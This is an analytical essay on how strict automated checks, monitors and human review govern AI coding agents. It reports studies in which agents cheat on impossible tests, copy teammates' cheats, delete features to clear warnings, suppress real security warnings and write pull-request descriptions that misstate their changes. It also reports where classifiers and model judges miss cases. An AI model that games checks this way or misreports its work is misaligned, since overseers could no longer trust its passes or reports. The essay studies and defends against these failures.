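An overseer can give an agent less reason to cheat by letting it stop. When Zhong and colleagues told models they could stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. People who want strict checks often want exceptions to be hard to get. These results suggest that it should still be easy for an agent to report that a check is wrong, even if only a person can grant the exception.

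Stricter instructions can reduce cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times on 60 impossible tasks before Ghosh added one sentence at a time to its instructions. It cheated eight times when told that an AI would review the session, and six times when told either that a person would review the work or that the session was recorded. The most effective sentence told it not to write code that fits only the tests, and it then cheated once. None of the sentences reduced its honest passes on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

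Other models respond less well. Kouremetis cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% by listing forbidden behaviour and threatening automatic failure. But eight of the 22 models still got false passes, and the stricter instructions increased cheating in four. Some of the cheating also moved to methods that are harder to anticipate. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, telling agents that a human auditor would review every file had no statistically reliable effect.

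These results favour being strict about a check's purpose over raising the threshold for passing it. It takes one sentence to tell an agent that a correct program matters more than a passing test, while with only a higher threshold, the agent has to work that out itself.

### More of the same, or a different check?

An overseer who finds false passes will probably want to add a second check. How much this helps depends on whether it misses the same bad changes as the first. If each check misses 20% of bad changes, and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. If both checks miss the same ones, 20% still get through.

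Tests without assertions can satisfy a coverage threshold at any level, so raising the threshold only adds more of the same kind of evidence. Mutation testing adds a different kind by checking whether the tests fail when errors are deliberately put into the code. A check written from the customer's requirements by someone who has not seen the code is even more independent, and could catch the shop's $50 mistake.

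A model that reads the work can catch cheats that fixed rules miss. In Ghosh's experiment, a model judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. But Zhong and colleagues found that model judges caught 86–89% of cheats on short puzzles and only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve this. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models rebuilt existing programs from scratch with internet access and instructions not to cheat. Nine model judges from three families then voted on whether each attempt was honest. They flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models but disagreed on 40–57%. The overseer would still need a person to settle those cases.

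Hidden tests are harder to game because an agent can't fit its code to tests it can't read. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but honest results got worse because agents could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the honest results, though it stopped only the cheating that depended on editing the tests. An overseer can combine the two approaches by showing the agent most of the tests and hiding the rest.

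Held-back tests lose their value if the agent can resubmit as often as it likes and learns each time which one failed. After fifty attempts, it may know most of what they contain. But informative refusals help an agent comply, as the studies of error messages found, so the overseer has to explain the rule in full without revealing the tests. For example, it can say that orders of $60 or more ship free without saying which orders it will try. A regulator can likewise publish a rule and keep its inspection cases secret.

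Even rejected work can spread cheating if other agents see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could read their teammates' submissions. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before anyone had submitted anything. Once they had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A team should therefore reject cheats and also keep them out of any record its agents can read.

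### Sampling work for human judgement

Some purposes are too vague for any automatic check, so a person has to look at the work. Reading everything would bring back the review workload that OpenAI's team tried to avoid, but reading a random sample takes less time. Suppose agents produce 2,000 passing changes a month and 3% of the passes are false. At half an hour each, reading all of them takes 1,000 hours, while reading a random 100 takes 50 hours and has a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass.

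The sample would catch only about three of the 60 false passes, so its main use is to show whether the checks work. It gives only a rough estimate of the false-pass rate. If reviewers find three false passes in 100 changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 8.5%. That is good enough for a typing mistake on an internal dashboard, but not for a payment system, where one false pass can be very expensive and a person may have to read every change that touches the money.

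The sample has to include work that no checker flagged. NIST, the American standards agency, used a model to search records of past tests for cheating and had people confirm every case it reported. That removes false alarms, but the model may still have missed some cases, as NIST acknowledges, and only a person who reads unflagged work can find those.

Sampling also lets an overseer truthfully tell agents that a person may review their work, and Sonnet cheated much less when told this. When reviewers find a false pass, they can write a new check for it and run that check on the month's other 1,900 changes, which is work that takes agents little effort.

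## What automated code repair shows about strict checks

Automated code repair is the closest practical test of whether cheap compliance labour justifies stricter rules, because the rules are explicit, a program checks whether the code breaks them, and an agent does the fixing. Even an agent that makes no attempt to game the tests can damage sound code by obeying a mistaken warning.

### Why developers ignored the warnings

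Static analysers used to find far more problems than developers wanted to fix. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three attempts, starting in 2006, to get Google's developers to use FindBugs, a program that searches Java code for likely bugs. Few people looked at the first version, a dashboard of nightly results. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the warnings were accurate but too unimportant to act on. The third version showed warnings during code review. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

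Google's later platform, Tricorder, has the 10% limit on complaints. Its team measures complaints by comparing reviewers' clicks on "Not useful" and "Please fix". Google reports in a book chapter on static analysis that the platform's overall rate of effective false positives is just below 5%. The limit kept developers' trust but excluded checks that would have caught real faults while raising too many false alarms.

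Google was stricter where it could automate the fix. Before making a check break the build, engineers ran it over the whole codebase, generated corrections and sent them to the teams that owned the code. Of the surveyed developers who received a correction, 57% were happy about it and only 2% objected. Automating compliance work was therefore leading to stricter rules long before AI agents. But Google made a check break the build only if it had no effective false positives and the problems it flagged were easy to fix. Agents can attempt a fix for almost any warning, so difficulty of fixing no longer limits which checks can be strict, but false positives still do.

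### Sort first, then repair

*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) presents a repair agent that doesn't assume every warning is right. It handles warnings from SonarQube, Sonar's code analyser, one at a time in three steps.

1. The agent reads the rule's documentation and the surrounding code, and can search for other places that use the same code. It then answers three questions: whether the rule really applies here, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix would break anything that works. It ends with a verdict of "true" or "false".
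2. If the warning is true, the agent edits the code, in several files if necessary. If it is false, the agent adds a suppression, usually a comment telling SonarQube to ignore that line.
3. A program builds the project, reruns SonarQube to confirm that the warning has gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the project's tests. If anything fails, the agent sees the error and tries again.

A warning in Nukkit, an open-source project, shows why the first step matters. SonarQube recommended deleting a private field that held the name of an enchantment because it found no code in the class that used the field. But the class relied on Lombok, a library that writes some of the code automatically. Lombok used the field to generate the function that creates each enchantment option. Another part of the program passed a name to that function, so deleting the field would break the call.

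A build would probably catch that mistake. But an agent trying to clear the warning might then delete the name from the call too. The program would build again and SonarQube would stop reporting the warning, but the enchantments would have lost their names. Only a test that checked for the names would catch this.

Joos and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. One of the researchers then inspected 291 results by hand, one for each SonarQube rule in the sample.

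| | Agent's verdict: true | Agent's verdict: false | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 696 | 304 | 1,000 |
| Passed the build, rescan and tests | 665 | 303 | 968 (96.8%) |
| Inspected by hand | 191 | 100 | 291 |
| Correct on inspection | 170 | 81 | 251 (86.3%) |

The 96.8% success rate overstates how well the agent repaired code. Almost a third of those successes are suppressions, which nearly always pass because they change nothing except the warning. In the inspected sample, the agent correctly repaired 170 of the 205 real warnings, or 83%.

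Eight of the 178 repairs that passed all three checks (about one in 22) were still wrong. Some of these may have departed from the rule's documentation without breaking anything.

The tests added surprisingly little to the other two checks. Without any checks, 249 bad edits would have got through. The build alone would have cut that to 123, and the rescan to the nine that were left for the tests to catch. Either the agent's edits rarely changed how a program behaved, or the tests rarely detected it when they did.

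One repair shows how an agent can fit its work to the tests without cheating. A trip-planning program opened compressed files without limiting their size, so an attacker could crash it with a small file that expands enormously. The agent added limits, including one on how far a file may be compressed. Two tests then failed because their files exceeded that limit, so the agent raised it until they passed. That was reasonable, but the final limit depended on whichever files happened to be in the tests. The program might now reject a user's timetable if it is more tightly compressed than those files.

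At 2.9 cents and 4.4 minutes per warning, the agent's labour is as cheap as advocates of stricter rules expect. SonarQube raised 95,083 warnings across all 132 projects that Joos and colleagues scanned. At the same rates, the agent could process them all for about $2,800 and 7,000 hours of computer time, which a company could spread over many machines. However, 95% of the warnings concerned "code smells", meaning code that works but may be hard to maintain, and only 0.1% concerned security vulnerabilities.

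### Silencing the wrong warnings

The agent misjudged 24 of the 291 inspected warnings, and in 19 of those cases it suppressed a real warning. Joos and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error, since a suppression doesn't change what the program does. That is true when the warning is about untidy code, but if it is about a security hole, the hole stays open and the next scan no longer reports it.

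Suppressions can also hide more than the one mistaken warning. The comment the agent usually adds silences every SonarQube rule on that line, including rules Sonar hasn't written yet. SonarQube's other method silences one rule for a whole function or class, including code added later. A suppression can become unnecessary when SonarQube improves. Later versions recognise the Lombok case, so a comment there would now only hide other warnings. After each upgrade, an overseer could have an agent remove every suppression, rescan the code and restore only those still needed.

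It is safer to require a reason for each suppression, as Böckeler did, and to count suppressions separately from repairs than to ban them. Suppressions are the easiest way around a rule, but under a ban, an agent could clear a false warning only by changing sound code.

Companies commonly judge a rule by how often its warnings lead to a change in the code, according to *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*. That measure becomes useless when agents act on every warning, and the count could also replace it. If a sorting agent marks 30 of one rule's 40 warnings as false, somebody should look at the rule. They should also read a few of those 30 warnings before rewriting it, since 19 of the 100 suppressions in the inspected sample were wrong.

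It is hard to sort false warnings from real ones because the answer often depends on what the developer intended. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) classifies developers' replies to review comments written by AI agents. Developers accepted the comment in 114 discussions and said the code was intentional in 112. Core developers said the code was intentional more often than they accepted the comment (81 against 54), while peripheral contributors did the reverse (31 against 60). Core developers may write better code or defend it harder. But they also know more about why the code is the way it is, whereas an agent that has just opened the project is more like a newcomer.

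### What a cleared finding proves

Repair agents can also fix a computer's settings. The US Defense Information Systems Agency publishes detailed security rules for operating systems and updates them every quarter. One vendor of automation software estimates that following the rules by hand takes about 16 hours per server each year. In *SHIELDS*, Hamara, Horne and colleagues (2026) had AI agents apply them to test machines running Rocky Linux.

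A scanner called OpenSCAP lists the rules that the machine breaks. One agent sorts these findings and sets aside any that look too dangerous to fix automatically. A second proposes a fix, and two others review the proposal for quality and safety. If they approve, the second agent changes the settings, and OpenSCAP checks that one rule again. The second agent gets up to three attempts per finding.

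OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had the best result, clearing 110 of 150 findings (73%) on the machine with the most findings. It cleared 32 of 60 on a medium machine and four of 13 on a small one. Hamara and colleagues suggest that the larger machine had more easy findings, such as wrong file permissions. The largest model in the test, Trinity Large, cleared only 37 of the 150. The large machine started with about 250 findings, but 100 of them are missing from the results. If those stayed open, gpt-oss-120b cleared about 44% of the original list.

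A cleared finding proves that one setting matched one rule when OpenSCAP scanned the machine. For many security rules, passing the check comes close to achieving the rule's purpose. If a rule forbids empty passwords and the machine has none, that purpose is met, whereas 100% test coverage may mean very little. In the model from the first section, q is probably high here.

The damage a fix causes is harder to see. Suppose a rule requires administrators to switch off a file-sharing service. On a test machine this affects nobody, but on an office server the staff lose access to their documents. The safety agent might not reject the fix, because it is instructed to do so only if critical services stop, the machine becomes unreachable or something important clearly breaks. For future work, Hamara and colleagues propose a formal way to undo changes and reviewers that consider the machine's own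 software.

The review gate also can't block a repair indefinitely, because the repairing agent is instructed to go ahead with its best plan after three rejections. The system is stricter about findings that involve disk partitions and file systems, where a mistake could stop the machine from starting. A fixed filter removes these findings before any agent can act on them.

### Removing the fault with the feature

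Deleting new code is often the easiest way to clear a warning about it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how often agents do this. She planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. The violations included a missing test for a new command and code that depended on the wrong layer. Agents either reviewed the change by themselves or received a list of violations from CodeAssure, a checker that Wynter's company sells. The list gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair.

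In the table, a repair counts only if the code still compiles and keeps its feature. Each model made 125 attempts under each condition. The last column gives the results when CodeAssure also flagged deleted files.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with full checker | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, checker without deletion check | Feature removed, full checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
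| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Automated code repair provides some of the best evidence for strict checks. All three models repaired at least roughly twice as many changes when a checker identified exactly what was wrong. Sonnet with the checker did twice as well as the larger Fable without it, at about a fifth of the cost. Nine free analysers with standard settings found only eight of the 31 violations, so project-specific rules added most of the value.

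The deletion check was necessary too, because without it Sonnet removed features about as often as when it worked alone. Some agents passed the check without serving its purpose. In 21 Python repairs across the whole study, the agent kept the file but deleted the behaviour the pull request had added. Wynter recommends extending the check to deleted functions.

An incomplete list of violations can also mislead an agent. One change broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five attempts, Haiku repaired only that call and stopped, although it had fixed all four every time without the checker.

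Wynter also included five pull requests with nothing wrong. Agents without the checker were asked to review them and fix any problems, and they edited the code or deleted the feature in 66 of 75 attempts. When CodeAssure had nothing to report, the agents made no changes in all 75 attempts. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, since one group had to look for problems and the other only had to fix those on a list. Still, an accurate checker can prevent needless changes as well as prompt useful ones. Because the violations were real, the study doesn't show what happens when a checker is often wrong.

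### Repair tools in daily use

At WhatsApp, a system called WhatsCode has fixed more than 1,000 linter warnings of 11 kinds. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus et al., 2025) reports that developers merged 9% to 100% of its unedited fixes, depending on the kind of warning. For labels that state which thread a piece of code should run on, developers merged 58% of the fixes that supplied a missing label but only 13% of those that corrected a wrong one. Correcting a wrong label takes an extra step, because somebody first has to work out whether the label or the code is mistaken.

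Acceptance also depends on whether anyone wants the warnings gone. WhatsApp had decided to eliminate an unsafe library, and a dedicated team reviewed the fixes for it. Developers merged 83% of those fixes unedited. For another kind of fix, whose reviewers were spread across the company, they merged 31% unedited, partly because people ignored the proposals.

The 83% leaves out fixes that people had to edit first. WhatsCode wrote 632 fixes for the unsafe library. Developers merged 252 as they were and 312 after changes, mostly minor ones to formatting or names. They abandoned the other 68, including 52 that could not be salvaged. So 89% of the fixes were useful, but only 40% needed no editing.

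Mao and colleagues observed similar bug rates in AI-written and human-written code, which is evidence against widespread damage, though they give no figures. They also found logical flaws that passed basic checks and appeared only under particular conditions. One team's code quality score rose from 45% to 64% while WhatsCode was in use. But the score counts linter warnings, which WhatsCode was meant to remove, so it can't show whether the app became more reliable.

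GitHub's Copilot Autofix works on a much larger scale. GitHub reports that the tool fixed more than 460,000 security alerts in 2025, in an average of 40 minutes, compared with 77 minutes for alerts fixed without it. The tool may save less time than these averages suggest, because developers can choose when to use its suggestions and may use them mostly for easy alerts. The figures also don't show how many fixes developers later reversed.

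A program can still be vulnerable after an alert closes. GitHub's *What is an Application Card?* warns that Autofix may leave the vulnerability in place, fix only part of it, introduce a new one or change what the program does. A newer version uses an agent that typically takes two to four minutes. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) says the agent validates its fix by rerunning CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, and then opens a draft pull request for a person to review. The rerun shows only that CodeQL no longer flags the code, so the alert also closes if the agent has rewritten the vulnerability in a form that CodeQL doesn't recognise.

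The agent also writes a summary of why its fix works, which usually helps but doesn't prove the fix is correct. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that badly mismatched the code, including some that described changes that weren't there.

Agents already help fix serious security flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found signs of coding agents in fixes linked to 469 published security advisories, 49 of them critical. GitHub took about 22 days on average to review these advisories and 19 days to review others from the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. The study did not test whether the fixes hold, which would require attacking the repaired programs.

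### How accurate must a check be?

Fixing every warning can do more harm than good, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an analyser raises 1,000 warnings and 600 are real, a *precision* of 60%. Fixing a real fault has a 2% chance of preventing an incident, so fixing all 600 prevents 12 on average. Each of the 400 needless fixes has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault, so together they add 20 on average. If a new fault does as much harm as an incident, fixing every warning leaves the company worse off by the equivalent of eight incidents.

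These rates are invented, but needless fixes can do harm. Joos and colleagues found six false warnings where following the rule would break the code, out of 62 warnings of the kinds an older repair tool could handle. The build and tests would catch some of that damage.

People would have ignored many of the warnings, so suppose they fix 40% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. Under a third policy, an agent sorts the warnings first, as accurately as CodeCureAgent did in the inspected sample. CodeCureAgent treated 186 of the 205 real warnings as real, along with five of the 86 false ones.

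| Policy | Real faults fixed | Needless fixes | Incidents averted | Faults added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fix what they think matters | 240 | 40 | 4.8 | 2.0 | +2.8 |
| Agents fix every warning | 600 | 400 | 12.0 | 20.0 | −8.0 |
| Agents sort the warnings, then fix | 544 | 23 | 10.9 | 1.2 | +9.7 |

Human neglect was useful here because most of the warnings people ignored were ones they were right to ignore. Agents that try to fix every warning remove that protection, but having them sort the warnings first restores it. Sorting raises the share of warnings they act on that are real faults from 60% to 96%, and agents that sort also repair more than twice as many real faults as people did.

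Without sorting, the analyser has to be more precise. If its precision is p, fixing all 1,000 warnings averts 20p incidents and adds 50(1 − p) faults. These are equal when p is 5/7, or about 71%. But the company already gets some benefit from its developers' work, so precision has to reach 79% before fixing everything is better than leaving the work to them. At 90%, the precision that corresponds to Tricorder's limit, fixing everything has a net benefit of 13, compared with 6.7 if developers do the work.

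The threshold depends heavily on what the rule is for. The second row of the next table repeats the example above. In the first row, an incident is ten times as harmful as a new fault. In the third, a fix has only a 0.1% chance of averting an incident, and the chance may be even lower for a rule about tidiness.

| Kind of rule | Precision needed to beat doing nothing | Precision needed to beat people |
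|---|---|---|
| Serious security rule | 20% | 27% |
| Ordinary bug rule | 71% | 79% |
| Tidiness rule | 98% | 99% |

An overseer can therefore be strict about a security rule even if it is often wrong, but should have agents enforce a tidiness rule only if the rule is almost never wrong or the fix can't change what the program does. Fixes that only adjust spacing usually meet the second condition. Most of SonarQube's warnings were about maintainability, so a policy of clearing every warning would mostly enforce the kind of rule that most needs to be accurate.

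The example has so far ignored that fixing a real fault can also break something. If 1% of these fixes break something, the precision needed to beat doing nothing rises from 71% to 83% for the ordinary bug rule. At 2%, even a perfect analyser brings no net benefit, because each fix is as likely to cause harm as to prevent it. With sorting, a 1% rate reduces the net benefit from 9.7 to 4.3. Better tests may then help more than a better analyser.

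The age of the code matters for the same reason. Code that has run for years without trouble probably has less serious faults left, but changing it is still risky. Google's chapter describes a warning about "dead" code, which nothing in the program calls. If a developer responds by adding a call to it, untested code starts running. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged while they were compiling new code to be real, compared with 21% of those in code already checked in. These figures reflect developers' opinions of what matters rather than measured precision, but the difference is large. A company that uses agents to tighten its rules could start by blocking new code that breaks them, and leave old code alone unless the warning concerns security.

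## What strict rules do to human reviewers

Checkers can't settle every case. A person has to review a case when a rule requires human approval, when an agent asks for an exception, or when a warning may be false. Agents add to this work by submitting more changes. They also encourage overseers to write more rules, because complying takes less human effort.

### How escalations add up

Suppose agents submit 200 changes a day and each rule sends 3% of them to a reviewer, rightly or wrongly. One rule escalates six changes a day. If the rules are independent, a change has a 74% chance of passing ten of them without being escalated, so ten rules escalate about 52 changes a day, and twenty escalate about 91. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each change can handle 40 in just under seven hours, which is enough for seven rules but not for eight.

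At 400 changes a day, twenty rules escalate 182. That total would be lower if the rules tended to flag the same changes, and higher if the agents worked faster. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each escalated change falls behind by 51 changes a day. To finish their share, they would have to spend less than four and a half minutes on each.

Reviewers also make more mistakes as they tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases, the reviewer's capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. The table applies that formula to the example, with a capacity of 40 cases. It also assumes that a few of the 200 changes have a serious fault, and that each rule has a 15% chance of escalating any given faulty change.

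| Rules | Changes escalated per day | Serious faults escalated | Reviewer's average reliability | Serious faults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38 | 68% | 100% | 68% |
| 10 | 52 | 80% | 97% | 78% |
| 20 | 91 | 96% | 72% | 69% |

Twenty rules escalate nearly every serious fault but stop barely more of them than seven rules do. About twelve rules work best here, stopping 79% of serious faults. In the model from the first section, extra strictness therefore raises reviewer cost and, once reviewers are past their capacity, also lowers q, the share of the rules' possible benefit that is achieved.

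These numbers are invented, and Turan did not fit the fatigue curve to data from real people. Turan's own simulation of 125 actions by a coding agent shows the same pattern. Escalating every action let more dangerous ones through than escalating 64% to 72% of them.

Security teams call this problem alert fatigue, and attackers exploit it by hiding a real attack among false alarms. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let a malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a guard that escalated 26%, the reviewer did not tire until after about 100 harmless actions.

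### What happened when the load doubled

Real reviewers seem to cope with a heavier load by commenting on a smaller share of the changes they review. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. Among changes that still got a human review with comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the load increased.

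The evidence on effort per change is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

However, the share of pull requests later reversed fell slightly while output per developer roughly doubled. This is a serious objection to the concern about reviewers. Perhaps much of the lost review had caught few faults, or tests and automated reviewers caught the faults that human reviewers would have found.

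Reverts miss many faults, though. A revert records a fault only if someone noticed it, traced it to one change and chose to undo that change. If a team finds the fault three weeks later, when other code depends on the change, it will probably write a fix instead. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or older faults. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes, which is mildly reassuring.

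Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold even as reverts became a smaller share of the total, so the share alone doesn't show the increase. Reverts also don't reveal undiscovered security holes or parts of the program that nobody at the company understands any more.

### Approving commands in Claude Code

Anthropic has directly measured approval fatigue in decisions much smaller than a code review. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares these manual approvals with "auto mode", in which a model-based classifier decides instead of the user.

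A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%.

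The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it had allowed. If either one could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped by less than one percentage point.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. They may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk. Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for an attentive reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

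That study also shows how overly frequent approval requests can lead users to turn them off. Among 290 reports of agents damaging files, failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt contained too little information. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

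### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. But when the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

People apparently pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A plan is also easier to judge. For example, a developer who asked for faster search results can see at once that a plan to replace the whole database goes too far. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, similarly suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start.

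People may reject plans mainly because they prefer another design or explained the task badly, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous step. Anthropic reported a test with dangerous commands but not one with dangerous plans. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it, so something still has to check its actions.

### Anthropic's interest and the classifier's errors

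Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, and Anthropic says business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. The company therefore gains if people trust the classifier.

The evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from the experiment. Among sessions that safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

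Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an earlier version of the classifier that checks the agent's actions. Reading files and editing them within the project needed no check. For most other actions, a model made a quick decision to allow or block, leaning towards blocking. If it chose to block, it reviewed the action again, reasoning step by step. The model saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not influence its decision. If the action was still blocked, the agent looked for a safer alternative, and a person took over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

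The quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, while the two stages together wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request does not give it permission to overwrite the shared history.

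Anthropic acknowledges that a careful person might do better on such cases, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But the August comparison suggests that few people stay careful through dozens of prompts.

Part of the classifier's advantage in auto mode is that the agent usually handles a false alarm itself by trying another route. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. Even at 0.4%, there would be 4,000, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 67 hours. An overseer can also let the agent respond first to warnings from other rules, and involve a person only if the agent gets stuck.

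### When the checks have passed

Strict checks may also make people less careful with work that passes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automated checks but had a hidden defect. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants still missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

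The time participants spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had dealt with the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The reviewer in the twenty-rule example has less than four and a half minutes per change, and would have trouble even with small tasks like these.

In other tasks, the checks failed visibly, which made people more alert for a short while. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after such a failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The experiment also can't show how closely people would have looked without checks, because every task had them.

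In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the worse prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recall her point in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and recommend that companies rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

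### The fourteen hours that remain

Regulatory audits have the same bottleneck. Paul and Nandy (*Governance-as-Code*, 2026) turned requirements of the EU AI Act into 43 automated checks. They tested the checks on a financial-advice chatbot and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The manual audit took 72 hours and found eight problems. The automated audit found the same eight and took 18 hours of labour, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures it flagged.

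Those 14 hours limit the saving. If better software eliminated the other four hours, the saving would rise only from 75% to 81%. To save more time, people would have to review each problem faster or let the software make the judgments.

Stricter rules would add to the 14 hours. Eight problems took 1.75 hours each, and at that rate an audit that flagged 39 problems would take about 72 hours again. A manual audit with the same coverage would also take longer, so automation would still help, but the company's staff would be as busy as before.

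Running the audit more often has a similar effect. The chatbot's team had audited it by hand every quarter, at 72 hours per audit, or 288 hours a year. Paul and Nandy designed their checks to run before every deployment, and the team rebuilt the chatbot's collection of documents weekly. If people spent more than about five and a half hours a week on flagged failures, the checks would take more of their time than the quarterly audits did. Most weekly checks should find fewer problems than a first audit, though, and they would catch errors months earlier.

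### Automated reviewers are checkers too

The obvious remedy is to let a model do the reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested this on 1,000 open-source changes, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The sample was chosen so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, for about $3 per change. Together, people and the model would have caught 82.1%.

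The model had more trouble with large changes, and with bugs that nobody could spot without knowing other parts of the project. On code from one large company, where such bugs are common, the models' performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

The benchmark counts the bugs that a model finds but not its mistaken comments. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change, so on 200 changes a day it would produce more than 1,200, and someone would have to decide which ones matter. Reading only the first three on each change would halve the number to review and miss few of the bugs found, because 89% of the bugs that the models found were in their first three comments. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which giving expert developers a model's review increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

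People were better than models at spotting hard-to-maintain code but worse at spotting severe bugs. An overseer could therefore have a model search every change for bugs and have people review the design.

### Ranking and limiting escalations

If a reviewer can handle only 40 changes, someone has to choose which 40. In the example with twenty rules, suppose a program ranks the 91 escalated changes by risk and the reviewer reads the top 40 while still fresh. If those 40 include 90% of the escalated serious faults, the reviewer stops 86% of all serious faults, compared with 69% when reading all 91 changes. The ranking improves on reading everything only if the top 40 include at least 72% of the escalated serious faults. A random choice of 40 would include only 44% of them.

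Some evidence suggests that selective escalation helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an experiment in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour than blanket oversight at the same false positive rate. Microsoft has argued for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

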